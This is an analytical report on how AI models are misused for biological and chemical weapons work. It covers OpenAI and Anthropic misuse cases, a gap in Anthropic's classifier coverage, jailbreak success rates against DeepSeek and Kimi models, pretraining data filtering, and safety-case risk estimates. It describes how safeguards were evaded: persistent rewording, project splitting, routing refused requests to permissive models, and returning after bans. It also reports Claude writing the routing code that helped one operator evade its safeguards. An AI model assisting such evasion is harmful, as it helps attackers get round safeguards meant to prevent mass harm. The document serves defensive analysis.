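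ChatGPT answered at least some of the questions. OpenAI staff described the instructions as patient and simple enough for a high-school biology student to follow. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate". This is better evidence than most attack success rates, because specialists read the answers. But the coverage doesn't include the number of answers they judged accurate, and an answer that convinces an expert can still fail in a laboratory.

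Pearl writes that the Journal did not fully explain how OpenAI found the conversations but strongly implied that the users were real people and not testers. OpenAI most likely found the conversations through its routine monitoring of biology conversations.

OpenAI banned the accounts but did not notify the authorities. The company said it refers such queries to law enforcement when it considers the danger credible. US law did not require a report, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). A bill introduced in June 2026, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents.

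In its reply to the Journal, OpenAI said it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. The bans support the last of these claims, at least for the users OpenAI caught, but some of those users had already received answers to their questions before they were banned.

The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* also reports from the investigation that employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release, and that executives told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often because that would block health researchers. If so, some of the answers may reflect OpenAI's decisions about what the models should answer, and users may not have had to bypass any safeguard to get them.

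### How many of the answers took a jailbreak

None of the coverage gives the number of users who needed a jailbreak, who simply asked, or who kept asking until ChatGPT complied. Developers need these numbers to decide what to fix, because better resistance to jailbreaks would have made little difference if most users simply asked.

Some indirect evidence suggests that plain or persistent questions were often enough to get dangerous answers. Constantin reports that OpenAI's internal tests had shown by 2024 that extended questioning could get increasingly dangerous biological guidance out of ChatGPT. In SecureBio's BioTIER tests, GPT-5.5, a later model, answered many hazardous questions without a jailbreak. However, The Decoder mentions a study which found that terrorist groups use every major chatbot and jailbreak them if necessary, so some of the ChatGPT users may have used jailbreaks too.

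Part of the difficulty is that persistence is a borderline case of jailbreaking. Someone who rewords a refused question until the model answers has got past a safeguard, but may not see this as an attack. Cisco's tests, which the same news stories covered, count gradual steering over several turns as an attack. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing how many of the conversations led to a harmful answer at the first request, how many did so after rewording, and how many involved a recognisable jailbreak.

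### Anthropic's five biology cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could help develop biological weapons. Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish such evidence about its own platform. Its investigators find suspicious activity through detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page.

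All five cases involved working scientists who got round Anthropic's ban on use in certain countries.

| Case | The work | What the biology classifier did | What Claude provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A grant application for making a virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked the requests | Later, editing of research write-ups |
| 2 | Experiments on how a dangerous virus adapts to mammals | Kept the work off Anthropic's stronger models | Study planning, data analysis and editing, from weaker models |
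| 3 | A grant application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system | Did not block it | A complete application in about an hour |
| 4 | A catalogue of natural toxins, and software to optimise them | Largely let it through | Help building both |
| 5 | Computer redesign of several toxins | Largely let it through | Research help and progress reports |

In the first case, Anthropic investigated after the classifier's block and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude and sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. The operator then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models, and added a test that failed if a sensitive request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the operator had presented as a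 way to reduce over-refusal.

Anthropic found that the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the original requests. But the scientists could still take the same questions to another company's model. Claude also later edited material from the same research. That material described the changes to the virus as a loss of function rather than a gain.

The researcher in the second case exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are in Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical, and argues that its safeguards limited the harm by forcing the researcher onto less capable models. That seems fair for these two models. But Haiku 4.5 answered most of BioTIER's hazardous prompts, so this protection depends on the weaker models remaining too weak to help much. As they improve, Anthropic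 will have to give them stronger safeguards too.

The other three cases needed no jailbreak, so a classifier that nobody could jailbreak would have let them through as well. Anthropic says its classifier allowed the toxin work by design, because the classifier is meant to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The grant application in the third case got through because it concerned weakening a virus.

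### Why intent stayed uncertain

Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. The research in the third case would be equally useful for weakening a virus and for preserving or strengthening its defences against the immune system. The toxin projects had largely medical aims, and many medicines come from toxins.

Much of Anthropic's suspicion therefore came from the circumstances of the work rather than the science. The research in the first case was planned at a military institute. In the fifth, the scientist asked Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and of viral proteins vague in progress reports. Several users hid their identity or location. These signs are worth investigating, but hiding a location is weaker evidence than it looks, because a scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to do so to use Claude for anything, including cancer research.

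Even the scientists doing the work may not know what it is for. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company chose its published cases because they were notable, so those cases can't be used to estimate how common such work is. Anthropic does not treat them as evidence that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer. It concludes that state-linked scientists routinely evade its controls to get help with dual-use research, and that developers need to check who their users are as well as what they ask.

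That recommendation follows from the last three cases, where a classifier reading only the text could not have settled the matter. It would help less in the first case, because researchers whom Anthropic turned away could still use a more permissive model.

The people in these cases also differ from those many experts worry about. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who thought the main threat from AI was that it would make it easier for less skilled people and states to develop such weapons. Anthropic's five cases all involve trained scientists, some with access to laboratories and state funding. Trained scientists need less help than novices but can do much more with it, and the public uplift trials have mostly studied novices.

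### Eleven months without biological classifiers

AI companies pay contractors to talk to their models and rate the answers, then use the ratings in training. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not been running on the platforms it used for this work. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time and generated around 133 million exchanges.

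The cause was a setting Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so the exchanges never reached the monitoring that might have caught a problem later. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less capable of the two kinds of attacker in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them, for instance as a red-teamer.

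To find out whether anyone had misused this access, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people typed during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, which left 62 for staff to read.

That is a small number for 133 million exchanges, and most of the people involved were presumably doing their jobs. But the search relied on one model to recognise harmful requests, and if it looked only at what people typed, it would have had trouble detecting requests disguised as ordinary research. The answers people received would have been more revealing, because they are harder to disguise.

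Searches of this kind can miss incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents from its cybersecurity tests after an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts. The search had overlooked another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The blogger Zvi (2026), reviewing the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, cites the episode as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved. The same doubt applies to misuse by people. Zvi recommends an outside review of the next report, since nobody had requested one for this report, but credits Anthropic for disclosing problems it could have kept quiet.

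When Anthropic assessed the risk from chemical and biological weapons in its first risk report, in February 2026, the classifiers were still off for contractors. The August report also raised one of the February ratings, for catastrophic harm from misaligned models, from very low to low. That rating does not cover biological weapons.

### Why the gap defeats a robustness score

A robustness score measures how well a safeguard works when it is on. In the chemical-weapons tests by Sharma and colleagues, attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against Claude with classifiers and 86% of the time without them. Suppose the same rates apply to a company whose classifiers cover 99% of its traffic. An attack sent by a random route would succeed about 5.2% of the time (0.99 × 4.4% + 0.01 × 86%), only slightly more often than with full coverage. But an attacker who knows which route lacks classifiers could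 send every attack through it and succeed 86% of the time.

Any contractor on the affected platforms could have avoided the biological classifiers without trying. Red-teamers wouldn't discover this gap by attacking the protected product, however long they spent. A test with insults wouldn't have revealed it either, because biological classifiers don't screen for insults.

A developer can look for such gaps by regularly testing every route into the model, including those for staff, contractors and business customers, with requests that its classifiers should block. If a request isn't blocked and logged, blocking or logging is switched off on that route. This is much cheaper than red-teaming, and it could have let Anthropic close its gap within days.

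### What goes unrecorded

Developers can count only the misuse they find. If OpenAI found 300 people asking about weapons and its monitoring catches 90% of them, about 333 people asked in total. If it catches only 10%, 3,000 people asked. Readers can therefore infer little about the true total from "hundreds" without an estimate of how many people OpenAI missed.

The people it missed probably also differ from those it caught. A trained scientist who asks about one technical problem at a time is harder to find than someone who openly asks for a weapon. Certain business services delete conversations immediately, which leaves nothing to search. The platform in Anthropic's first case used one of these services.

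Police records could help estimate how many dangerous users a developer's monitoring misses, because they don't depend on that monitoring. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* relays an account of an arrest in India in which an investigator said the suspect had used ChatGPT. In cases like this, OpenAI could check whether it had flagged the suspect's account before the arrest. Enough of these checks would give a rough estimate, though it could be too low, because people the police catch may also be easier for OpenAI to catch.

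Logs also have no control group, so they can't show what users would have done without the model. Pearl describes a report that members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, asked a chatbot how to modify their motorcycles for jumping and later used the motorcycles in a successful attack, but points out that a good book on the subject would probably have helped them too. Similarly, the scientist whose grant application Claude drafted in an hour could presumably have written it without Claude, and nobody knows how much longer that would have taken or whether the application would have been worse.

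Records that reach the public are also skewed. Users post screenshots of a chatbot being offensive, but someone who has obtained help with a weapon has strong reasons to keep quiet, and so does the developer. The public therefore sees many mild failures and very few dangerous ones, whatever the true numbers are.

### How real attempts differ from laboratory attacks

In most laboratory tests, one attacker faces one model and succeeds by finding the right prompt. In the cases developers have described, people more often changed something other than the prompt.

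| What people did | Where it appears | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Kept questioning the model | OpenAI's internal tests in 2024, possibly some of the ChatGPT users | Cisco's longer conversations |
| Presented the work as legitimate research, or described it vaguely | Anthropic's biology cases | BioTIER's dual-use questions, in part |
| Split a project across many sessions | Anthropic's surveillance and conventional-weapons cases | OpenAI's test of its account monitoring, in part |
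| Moved to a weaker or more permissive model | Anthropic's first two biology cases | None, though benchmarks compare models |
| Returned under a new identity after a ban | Anthropic's first biology case | None |

Anthropic mentions explicit attempts to evade its classifiers but does not describe a universal jailbreak in any of the five biology cases. People could still be using universal jailbreaks, and a developer may be least likely to notice misuse that relies on one that works well.

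Safeguards may be particularly weak against users who split up a project, because each request can look harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from a user in Iran who was building tools to spy on people. Anthropic found that its safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the work into smaller pieces and spread them over later sessions. A group developing guided rockets in Yemen used the same approach and got past some of the blocks, though its test launch appears to have failed. These projects were largely software, which is easy to divide into harmless-looking parts. A biology project can be divided too, but the user still has to do the laboratory work between questions.

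Researchers could give red-teamers a whole project instead of a list of questions, and let them open new accounts and switch between models. The developer's monitoring staff would work as usual, without knowing which accounts belonged to the red-teamers. Researchers would then measure the share of the project completed before the developer stopped the red-teamers, which is closer to what a real attacker cares about than the success rate of a single prompt.

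The records suggest that strong classifiers change what people do. In the first case, the platform's operator could have looked for a way to jailbreak Claude, but apparently found it easier to send biology questions to other models. That is a success for Anthropic's safeguards, but how much it reduces the danger depends on how capable those other models are.

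## Open-weight models and the choice open to an attacker

If Claude refuses a request, the person who made it can ask another company's model, or download an open-weight model and run it privately, where classifiers and account bans don't apply.

### What remains after a download

An attacker who removes the refusal training from their own copy of an open-weight model no longer needs a jailbreak, so tests of jailbreak resistance apply only to people who leave their copy unmodified. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the open-source AI research group EleutherAI, argues that refusal training and input filters are plausible defences only when people use a model through a service that its developer monitors.

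Mistakes in an open-weight release are also hard to correct. The developer can release a better version, but it can't recall or update the copies people already have. One skilled person can remove a model's refusals and share the altered copy, so other attackers don't need the same skill.

Hosted models can have a similar weakness if developers let customers train them further. *Illusory Safety* (2025), from FAR.AI, reports that such training could make three hosted models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and an open-weight DeepSeek model comply with harmful requests. But the developer of a hosted model can inspect the training data or withdraw the service.

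### Jailbreak tests of Chinese models

A company can add filters to its hosted service that a downloaded copy of the model lacks, so test results for one may not hold for the other.

FAR.AI tested the hosted version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026. The model refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, then tried three jailbreaks, which they estimate would take an attacker about 15, 45 and 150 minutes. Success rates were between 98% and 100% in every domain. The quickest jailbreak worked every time. Someone had posted it on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro without changes.

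The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the jailbreak tax gave little protection. Struppek and colleagues present the result as a warning about open-weight releases, but it also shows a failure of DeepSeek's hosted service that the company could still fix. A downloaded copy should be at least as easy to jailbreak.

Unlike Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did no better in biology than in other subjects. This fits the idea that a single weakness can affect every subject when a model relies on refusal training. However, the test included no mild content.

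The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloads the weights of Chinese models and runs them on its own servers. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the most capable open-weight model when the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models tested, but many more than the American ones. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI tested each model as an attacker would encounter it, with all the usual safeguards on for the American models and no added filters for GLM-5.2.

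In these results, GLM-5.2 appears to resist jailbreaks better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and CAISI thinks it may also resist them better than other Chinese open-weight models. But CAISI tried only public jailbreaks, and it graded whether answers were compliant and detailed, not whether they were correct. It also describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since they can remove the model's refusals altogether. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI also ran its 2025 tests of earlier DeepSeek models on downloaded weights, and those models gave harmful answers to public jailbreaks.

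Kimi models from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, show the same contrast between direct requests and jailbreaks. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they used one short, reusable attack. The attack worked in every domain they tested, including chemical and biological weapons.

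Fox News' *Moonshot AI probes Kimi model after bioweapon instruction findings* reports that a researcher, Peter Garrigan, manipulated a Kimi model into giving instructions for biological weapons and assassinations. Moonshot opened an internal investigation in response. One researcher's success doesn't show how often such an attack works or whether the instructions were correct. The investigation could lead to better safeguards in Moonshot's own service and in later models, but not in copies people have already downloaded.

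Such problems are best found before the weights are public. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, which left outsiders 11 days to test the model while the company could still hold the weights back. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government institutes, focused on hacking, not biology. FAR.AI's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 9 November, five days after the date by which Moonshot had planned to publish that model's weights.

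### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

The main alternative is to keep a model from learning dangerous material. Developers can filter it out of the text they use for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model gains most of its knowledge. Even if an attacker then removes the model's refusals, its answers can still be poor.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, the paper behind EleutherAI's post, tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Their filter had two stages:

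1. A program searched each document for words on a list of terms related to dangerous biology. About 92% of documents contained too few of these words to need a closer look, so they stayed in.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged to contain dangerous knowledge.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word search had flagged. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

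The researchers measured the effect with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In one format, which required judging each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge or common sense.

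Anthropic had a more modest result with a filter for all CBRN weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter cut the model's margin over random guessing by 33% on a test of harmful knowledge. If guessing scores 25% and an unfiltered model scores 55%, the filtered model would score about 45%, so it would still have a good deal of that knowledge.

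Filtering dangerous material out of the training data weakens the link between mild and dangerous failures, even in an open-weight model. A model that has learned nothing about weapons could still write insults, because they require no special knowledge. An attack success rate could fail to reflect this protection at all, because a filtered model may comply with a dangerous request but give a useless answer.

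Moonshot has tried filtering on a much larger model, though to limit hacking ability. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which belongs to a class of models with about 3 trillion parameters. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It therefore failed about twice as many tasks, but it still did better than its predecessor.

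### How long the protection lasts

Methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training, where each step is one small update to the model. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed from the pretraining data. These models resisted relearning the material much better than models with other safeguards. Further training on unrelated text, which quickly undid one of the other methods, did not change the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

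Ten thousand training steps cost very little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker could reverse the filtering in O'Brien's models for less than $100, assuming the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model.

Filtering also doesn't help much if someone gives the model the missing information. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well after reading the relevant summary. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, stopped the models from using the summaries. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that both trained the model further and supplied the text.

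O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a novice who has a pile of papers and needs help working out which parts apply to a failed experiment. The study's multiple-choice test did not measure that kind of help. The models tested were also fairly weak, and a stronger one might infer more of what the filter removed.

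Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Most are open-weight. The developers of two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, have already left many viruses out of the training data.

The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out viral proteins worked better on larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins (95% confidence interval: 13% to 60%). For other proteins, they improved 99% as much.

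However, the effect of filtering varied widely between viruses. In the largest model, one virus family accounted for more than three quarters of the loss in performance in one test, and it was the only family with a clear loss in the mutation test. Filtering had the largest effect where the unfiltered model had performed well, so the average may overstate the protection for other viruses.

Further training on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one specialised chip and cost $47 to $79. At the same prices, it would cost about $14 to $15 for a model with 650 million parameters and about $1 for one with 150 million. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, retraining a model with 3 trillion parameters would cost roughly $47,000 to $79,000. This crude extrapolation from protein models suggests that filtering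 could deter most individuals, though not a state, from retraining the largest models. However, if one person shared a retrained model, others could use it without repeating the training.

The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the work, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), calls filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable" and says developers have sometimes cited it to justify releasing weights openly. The cost figures are a good reason to reject that justification when filtering is the only safeguard and the missing data is easy to get. Separate research by Scale AI and several partners found that harmful knowledge may persist in filtered biological models such as Evo 2, and that common techniques can recover it.

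These tests measured predictions about viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues also left out the cost of finding and preparing the data. That omission matters little for proteins, since most of the data is public. Where data is not public, restricting access could keep filtering effective for longer, because the filtered models mostly failed to make up for missing viral families by learning from other viruses.

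Filtering pretraining data is less attractive for a hosted model. A developer can retrain a classifier when a new threat appears, but changing what a model learned in pretraining is far more expensive. Filtering also takes knowledge away from legitimate researchers. As a partial remedy, O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting a filtered model consult a library of dual-use material only when it is working for a trusted user. This works only on a hosted service, where the developer controls the library.

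### Whether the weakest model sets the level of protection

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that everyone's safety depends heavily on the capable models with the weakest safeguards that people can access. If one model refuses to help, an attacker will probably try several others. The attacker may give up, attract the attention of security staff, or find a model they can break. An open-weight model makes success more likely because nobody monitors a private copy.

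Applied to weapons, the argument is:

1. An attacker can choose among all the available models.
2. At least one model that is good enough for the attacker's purpose has weak safeguards, or safeguards the attacker can remove.
3. So better safeguards on the other models will not stop that attacker.

The first premise is true of determined attackers. The operator in Anthropic's first biology case sent questions to more permissive models, and FAR.AI's tests suggest that someone seeking help with chemistry could jailbreak some hosted models for a few hundred dollars. But not everyone looks for a more permissive model. The people OpenAI banned for asking about poisons and biological weapons had used ChatGPT, one of the best-known chatbots.

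Running the best open-weight models privately is also difficult. At one byte per parameter, a model with 3 trillion parameters needs about 3 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most people would have to use a hosting company, which could add classifiers and monitor accounts. Rules for hosting companies could restore some of the protection that an open release removes, though not against a group that can pay for its own hardware.

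The disagreement is mostly about what counts as "good enough" in the second premise. GLM-5.2 is similar in general ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, months after Anthropic and OpenAI first decided that their models needed special protections against biological misuse. If biological ability has kept pace with general ability, people can now download models about as capable as those the companies thought too risky to release without such protections.

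But those decisions were precautions, and the Active Site trial found no clear benefit from models of that period. Anthropic's stronger claim, of significant uplift, is about Fable 5. If only models at that level can give the most dangerous help, and open models have not reached it, the safeguards on Fable 5 still restrict access to help that an attacker can't get elsewhere.

Those safeguards delay attackers' access to dangerous abilities. Suppose a hosted model gains a dangerous ability in January and open models trail by eight months. Good safeguards would keep that ability from most attackers until September. By then, hosted models would probably have gained new abilities that also need guarding, so their safeguards would still be useful. But anyone who could run the open model would have the January ability, and the delay would have helped only if governments and laboratories had used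 it to prepare.

The weakest-model argument therefore holds for abilities that open models already have, but not for those that only the best hosted models have. If attackers go to the capable model with the weakest safeguards, the most useful improvement is to strengthen that model's safeguards, and weakening those on other models would only give attackers more choice.

### How far open models trail

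CAISI estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in general ability. It later compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which put GLM-5.2 about six months behind when it came out in June. In hacking, GLM-5.2 was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so the gap there was about four months.

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gives no such figure for biology. The closest evidence comes from two written science tests that each cover biology, chemistry and physics. The table compares them with a test of how far models can get in exploiting software flaws.

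| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| Science olympiad problems | 74.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% |
| Exploiting software flaws | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |

GLM-5.2 was close to the American models in written science. It scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on the graduate-level questions, and its shortfall on the olympiad problems was within the margin of error. But it did only a little over half as well as either American model at exploiting software flaws. A gap of a few months can therefore mean a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly.

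The science scores do not establish that open models have caught up in dangerous biology. All three models score above 90% on the graduate-level questions, so a better model could not score much higher. Neither science test measures whether a model can work out why an experiment failed or guide someone through a long project, and a stronger model could be much more helpful with those tasks.

Measuring the lag in biology would be fairly simple. Researchers could give each new open-weight model the same troubleshooting and laboratory-planning tests already used on the leading hosted models, then find the earliest hosted model with a similar score. They should test versions with the refusals removed, since an attacker can remove them and refusals would make the model look less capable than it is. CAISI's published comparison left refusal training in place. A lag of a year in laboratory troubleshooting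 would be a strong reason to keep investing in safeguards for the best hosted models, while a lag of a few weeks would make the safety of open releases much more urgent.

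## How robustness enters estimates of risk

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can help a developer judge whether a safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break is strong enough, which the time alone doesn't show. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer, to show how developers could use hours of red-teaming to estimate expected harm. It covers only misuse by novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

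Their method follows guidance that the UK institute had already published. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to do five things:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they work, some of it from outsiders.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks will appear.
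5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and let others review the reasoning.

### From attack effort to expected harm

The calculation is simple in outline:

risk = number of attempts × average chance of success × damage per success

An attempt is more than two weeks of effort by a novice to cause large-scale harm. The developer calculates the risk that the model adds by subtracting the risk with no model available from the risk with the protected model.

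Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice needs 90 answers and can make use of three a day. With an unprotected model, that takes 30 days. If getting past the safeguards takes 20 days in total, the novice needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success. Clymer and colleagues write this as:

*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*)

Here *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is the number per day, and *E*(*r*) is the time it takes to get *r* answers past the safeguards. The two *p* functions give the chance of success after a given time, with safeguards (post) and without them (pre). Someone willing to spend only 30 days would run out of time before getting all the answers, so the developer also needs to estimate how long people would persist.

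The developer estimates *E*(*r*) by recording the time red-teamers spend trying to get answers to a set of harmful requests. To avoid underestimating real attackers, the developer hires people who are better at jailbreaking than novices, pays them by results and lets them start with the easiest requests. The red-teamers can also buy jailbreaks from other people.

The developer has to test bans separately, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would have little time to look for jailbreaks. Instead of banning them, the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty. A second team measures how long the penalty should be by trying to open new accounts despite identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure for methods the team can't legally try.

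Safeguard updates are also hard to test realistically. The imaginary developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has found. A red-teamer with a working jailbreak could finish the whole list of requests before the next update, but a real attacker has laboratory work to do between requests. During the test, the developer therefore also updates the safeguards after every three successful requests.

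Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden failure, in which a universal jailbreak makes all safeguards useless. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the developer's limit, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. A developer that could repair the safeguards or withdraw the model within one month would have acted in time. But the three-month delay depends on the numbers chosen for the simulation, and the argument fails for any attack that needs only a few days of help.

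Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Red-teaming can measure how much time safeguards add for an attacker, but estimates of the number of attempts and the damage rest mostly on expert judgement. The model also assumes that AI changes the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. It covers only novices, so it would have left out all five of Anthropic's published biology cases, which involved working scientists.

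### A worked example

The effect of safeguards on risk also depends on what people do when a model refuses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attempt succeeds 1% of the time without AI and 3% of the time with a model's full help. Suppose also that safeguards stop 80% of attackers from getting any of that help.

| Situation | Average chance of success | Expected successes in 100 attempts |
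|---|---|---|
| No model | 1% | 1 |
| Model without safeguards | 3% | 3 |
| Safeguards stop 80% of attackers | 1.4% | 1.4 |
| Same, but those stopped use a model that gives half the extra help | 2.2% | 2.2 |

The average in the third row is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3%. In the fourth row, the people the safeguards stop have a 2% chance instead of 1%, so the average is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 3%.

Access to the second, weaker model halves the apparent benefit of the safeguards, from 1.6 percentage points to 0.8. But if the developer had never released its stronger model, everyone would have used the weaker model and succeeded 2% of the time. Releasing the stronger model therefore adds 0.2 percentage points with safeguards and 1 point without them. The safeguards still prevent 80% of the risk that this developer adds, and most of the remaining increase comes from the weaker model.

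Anthropic made a similar distinction in its February 2026 risk report. It estimated how much risk its models add to the risk from other developers' models, and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. For known chemical and biological weapons, it judged both risks to be "very low but not negligible".

The example also assumes that the 20% who get through are no more dangerous than the rest. Suppose instead that 20 of the 100 attackers are skilled, with a 3% chance of success unaided and 9% with the model, and that the other 80 have a 0.5% chance unaided and 1.5% with the model. The averages are still 1% and 3%. If the safeguards stop all the unskilled attackers and none of the skilled ones, the average is 0.2 × 9% + 0.8 × 0.5%, or 2.2%, even if nobody turns to another model. The safeguards stop 80% of the people but remove only 40% of the added risk.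 A safety case therefore needs evidence on who gets through as well as how many, since people who are good at jailbreaking may or may not be good at biology.

Uplift matters at least as much, because if full help raised the chance of success from 1% to only 1.2%, removing the safeguards altogether would add very little risk. The tripling in the example is slightly above the top of the range that the Active Site laboratory trial found plausible for models from mid-2025, and newer models may help more.

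### Whether ten hours of jailbreaking matters

Critics of the focus on jailbreaks argue that a weapons project takes months, so having to spend ten hours breaking a model's safeguards would deter almost no one. Ten hours is about 1% of six months of full-time work (about 1,040 hours).

The model of Clymer and colleagues supports this argument if the jailbreak is universal and keeps working. Finding the jailbreak takes the attacker ten hours, no matter how many answers they need, so the safeguards delay the project by about a day. The three main replies are that many attackers couldn't find the jailbreak in ten hours, that they might get caught while trying, and that the developer might fix the weakness.

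The reply that jailbreaking takes skill has the best evidence. The ten-hour figure is for an expert, and only about a quarter of the participants in Gray Swan's November contest broke any model. Tests of Anthropic's latest classifier design suggest that even experts may need much longer to break the best-defended models.

However, a novice doesn't need the skill if someone else has published a jailbreak, as happened with DeepSeek's models. In February 2026 Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak that had worked against its classifiers since May 2025. Its contractors had also found none for sale in private forums, although Anthropic acknowledged that they may not have got into the right ones. The company pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, which is more than the budget of the novice in the safety case. Anyone who finds one therefore has a good reason to report it instead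 of selling it to a novice.

The evidence on detection is mixed. OpenAI's reviewers identified every active red-teamer in a two-day sample, but the operator Anthropic banned in its first biology case returned within days. In February, Anthropic said it had lowered the priority of offline monitoring because the results weren't useful enough to act on. This weakens any argument that relied on Anthropic's monitors to catch people at the time.

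Anthropic has since introduced a method in which Claude assesses each conversation immediately after replying. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Claude Fable 5 the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless conversations. It also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. These figures cover all kinds of misuse and measure agreement with another classifier, which a good jailbreak might also fool, so they don't show how often Anthropic would catch someone working on a weapon.

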